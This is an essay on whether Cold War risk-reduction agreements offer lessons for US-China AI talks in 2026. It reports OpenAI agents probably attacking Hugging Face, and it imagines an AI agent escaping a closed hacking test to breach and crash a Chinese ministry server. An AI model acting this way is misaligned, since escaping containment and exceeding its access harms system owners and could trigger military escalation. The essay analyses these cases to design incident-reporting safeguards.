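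| Dangerous military activities, June 1989 | Rules for forces that stray over a border or disrupt each other's command networks | Border incidents could end in shooting |

### What the agreements would have changed

The hotline, which dated from 1963, had the longest record of use. It carried only typed text until the fax link opened in 1986. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

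Washington would not have known to send a similar explanation in November 1983, because it did not grasp the extent of the Soviet alert until weeks later. Better equipment would therefore have made no difference. The Reagan administration had already proposed the fax link in May 1983, six months before the exercise.

The Stockholm Document, adopted by 35 states, addressed the fear that a military exercise might turn into an attack. A host could not refuse an inspection and had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Under these rules, NATO would have had to announce its land exercise of autumn 1983, which involved 40,000 soldiers. It would not have had to announce Able Archer, because the thresholds were based on numbers of troops and tanks, and a command-post exercise has few of either. The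 Soviet air force could also have armed its squadrons without notifying anyone.

Notice of nuclear exercises was a separate problem, and some American officials saw it early. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defence secretary, raised it over a worldwide nuclear exercise called Night Train 84. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive published in 2013, he wrote that holding the exercise "could show strength of purpose", but that others might see in it an intention to use nuclear weapons. A realistic rehearsal of nuclear release can have both effects because it resembles the real thing.

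A useful notice of Able Archer would have given the dates, the headquarters taking part and, most importantly, the alert stages that would only be simulated. In a memorandum republished by the National Security Archive, Leonard Perroots, the American air force intelligence chief in Europe, recalled that his forces were in a simulated "State Orange", one of NATO's alert stages. He also reported that KGB analysts had predicted a Western attack from that stage. In September 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to announce nuclear exercises, promising 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. Able Archer was a NATO staff exercise, so that agreement probably would not have covered it.

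Perroots's suggestion to move the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November needed no agreement. It would mainly have helped the Americans, because a halt in Soviet flights would have stood out in an ordinary week. The idea is sensible and easy to carry out, but the case for it, like the case for announcing Able Archer, rests on plausibility, since nobody can test how 1983 would have gone with the exercise on a different date.

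Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange routine notices of missile tests and treaty inspections in standard formats. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. That two hostile governments keep up this exchange is good evidence that they find it useful, though it does not prove that the exchange has prevented a war. It also would not have helped Stanislav Petrov, whose satellite warning system falsely detected incoming missiles.

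A launch notice also has to reach the crews watching the radar. In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crews. The crews reported a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. The 1988 agreement did not cover a Norwegian research rocket, but a notice under it could have failed to reach the crews in the same way.

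There is little public record of the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities being used. It dealt with accidental border crossings, whereas American crews in the early 1980s had flown toward Soviet airspace on purpose. It did not cover airliners, although the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1985 to link their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. One clause covered interference in command networks, a problem that AI now raises. An officer who found such interference and thought nearby forces of the other side were causing it could tell them, and they had to stop it if they found he was right.

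Most of these agreements came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and relations improved, so it is hard to tell how much they made the two countries safer and how much they came about because the danger had already passed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on later talks, recalls that in November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The agreement rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not stop either country from using AI to interpret satellite data. A leader could therefore make the decision personally and still rely on software's conclusion.

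The next step came in September 2026, when China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", SI being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Beijing confirmed both the next day but wrote "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November 2026".

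Bessent had described the channel as an emergency line and wanted protocols for runaway agents and non-state attackers. On 10 November he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

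Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed to start no major military operation without a human being involved. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, but it is the American account of a conversation, and according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz adds that China's account mentions no limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike.

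On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had used those words in 1985.

The leaders therefore did discuss AI in November, but the officials' dialogue was separate. United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported from Taiwan that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue for the 27th. In an opinion article for Caixin on the 24th, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. No report that the session took place has been found, so it is unknown whether the two governments met their deadline.

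### An American agent in a Chinese network

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Suppose Chinese warships are exercising around Taiwan and American carriers are on their way. An American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on what it believes is a closed network. Overnight the agent finds a way out and breaks into a server at China's transport ministry that the Chinese army also uses to book trains and ferries for its troops. The agent copies some files, and the booking system crashes.

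The company has the best evidence because its logs record the agent's commands, but the logs help only once someone reads them. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. During a crisis, Chinese technicians would be watching their networks closely and might well find the agent first. The American government might not know about the agent or the crash. It might learn from intercepted communications only that Chinese commanders had become agitated, and wonder what they were planning.

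If the company does notice, it has to tell an American official who can speak to Beijing that night without first consulting many others in Washington. That official has to reach a Chinese duty officer, who has to reach the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The company's lawyers are likely to cause delay. In 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong newspaper report, Bessent blames OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and insists that laboratories take responsibility for their agents. He is right to want that, but a company that expects punishment has a reason to spend another day checking its facts before it reports. A fixed reporting deadline, with milder penalties for firms that meet it, would reduce the incentive to wait.

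On the Chinese side, trade officials have run the dialogue so far, and a warning could stop at their ministry, as Norway's did in Moscow, unless they have a direct line to the military. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary published before the November round, called on the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

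Speed matters because a warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has found the intruder. In an invented example, Chinese analysts initially think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington would manage to warn them first in 40 per cent of accidents, and would send the same warning as a trick in only 5 per cent of attacks. An early warning is then eight times as likely after an accident, so receiving one should raise the analysts' estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 89 per cent. A denial after discovery is almost no evidence of an accident, since Washington would deny attacking in either case.

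On the same numbers, analysts who receive no warning should lower their estimate of the chance of an accident to 39 per cent, because attackers are more likely to stay silent. Failing to use an existing channel therefore looks suspicious, so the two governments would be unwise to announce one and leave it unstaffed.

The Chinese government would still want proof. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The company could at least give the times of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and the commands it ran on the Chinese server. It could also announce exactly when it would shut the agent down and let Chinese technicians watch the traffic stop, but an intelligence agency could do the same with its own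 agent, so this would not rule out a deliberate attack.

Cryptography could help a little. During every test, the company's computers could add some random characters to each log entry and turn the result into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry and that nobody can turn back into the original. The company would publish the hashes as the test ran. After an accident, it could hand over only the entries about the Chinese server, and investigators could check them against the published hashes to confirm that nobody had written them afterwards. Investigators still would not know whether the log was complete or whether an intelligence officer had given the agent its task.

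Both sides would withhold some information. The United States would not want to disclose the software flaw the agent used if American spies also use it, and China would not want to reveal which other infected machines it had found. The model could stay secret, because China does not need a copy of it to check what the agent did.

Restraint in raising readiness would mean choosing precautions that protect without threatening the other side. Chinese officers could disconnect the server, book trains by telephone and put more staff on watch, but they would wait before moving missile launchers out of their bases. If American commanders saw launchers move anyway, they would consider whether the intrusion was the cause and ask Washington before arming anything themselves. Governments could write guidance for these decisions before a crisis. Perroots advised similar restraint in 1983, but the President's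 Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote, in a passage reprinted with his memorandum, that the officers in 1983 had acted "out of instinct not informed guidance".

Waiting is risky because launchers still in their bases would be easier to destroy if the intrusion were the start of a real attack. China might reasonably accept that risk for a few hours if the agent had entered only a railway booking system. If the agent had entered the network that controls China's nuclear forces, Chinese commanders might not wait at all, and it would be hard to blame them.

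### Lies, secrets and unanswered calls

An attacker could misuse these safeguards. Germany explained away the troops on the Soviet border in 1941, and the Soviet Union used an exercise to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. A government could likewise attack a network, report an accident and ask for patience. The best defence is to use a notice as a reason to check before responding, and to keep precautions that threaten nobody in force until the check is done. The victim can learn from even a false notice where to look. This defence works less well for AI than it did for armies, because inspectors near Minsk could count tanks, while a log does not directly show intent.

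Openness can also expose weakness, which is a serious concern for China because it relies on hiding some of its missiles. The agreements of the 1980s required less disclosure than critics feared. A launch notice gives the date and the launch and impact areas but not how well the missile performs, and the Stockholm rules let states keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. Beijing does not reject every such arrangement. It gave Washington advance notice when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Reporting an escaped AI agent would still be embarrassing, because a state would be telling a rival that a leading laboratory cannot control its own software.

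The worry with the most evidence is that nobody will answer. China cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks and could also suffer if they break down. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

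Routine use would partly address this problem. Operators of the Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knew the other was there. If an AI channel carried reports of minor incidents every month, its staff would know one another before a crisis. Beijing has also answered an important call. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. Milley described the call to the Senate the following year. It is the closest public parallel between the two countries to the reassurance Washington might have given Moscow in 1983.

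The 1980s suggest that a government can reassure a rival without losing the pressure that arming should create, though some supporters of a hard line object that it cannot. NATO went on deploying its missiles while Reagan improved the hotline, and Moscow still traded away its SS-20s in 1987. The United States also combined pressure with talks in November 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The analyst Kyle Chan even thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to talk.

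Export controls would keep their bargaining value even if Beijing were sure that no American AI was about to disarm it. The objection is stronger when the pressure comes from the fear of being disarmed. If an American government relied on China's fear for its missiles to win concessions, every honest reassurance would weaken its leverage, so it would have a reason to leave Chinese commanders afraid during a crisis over Taiwan.
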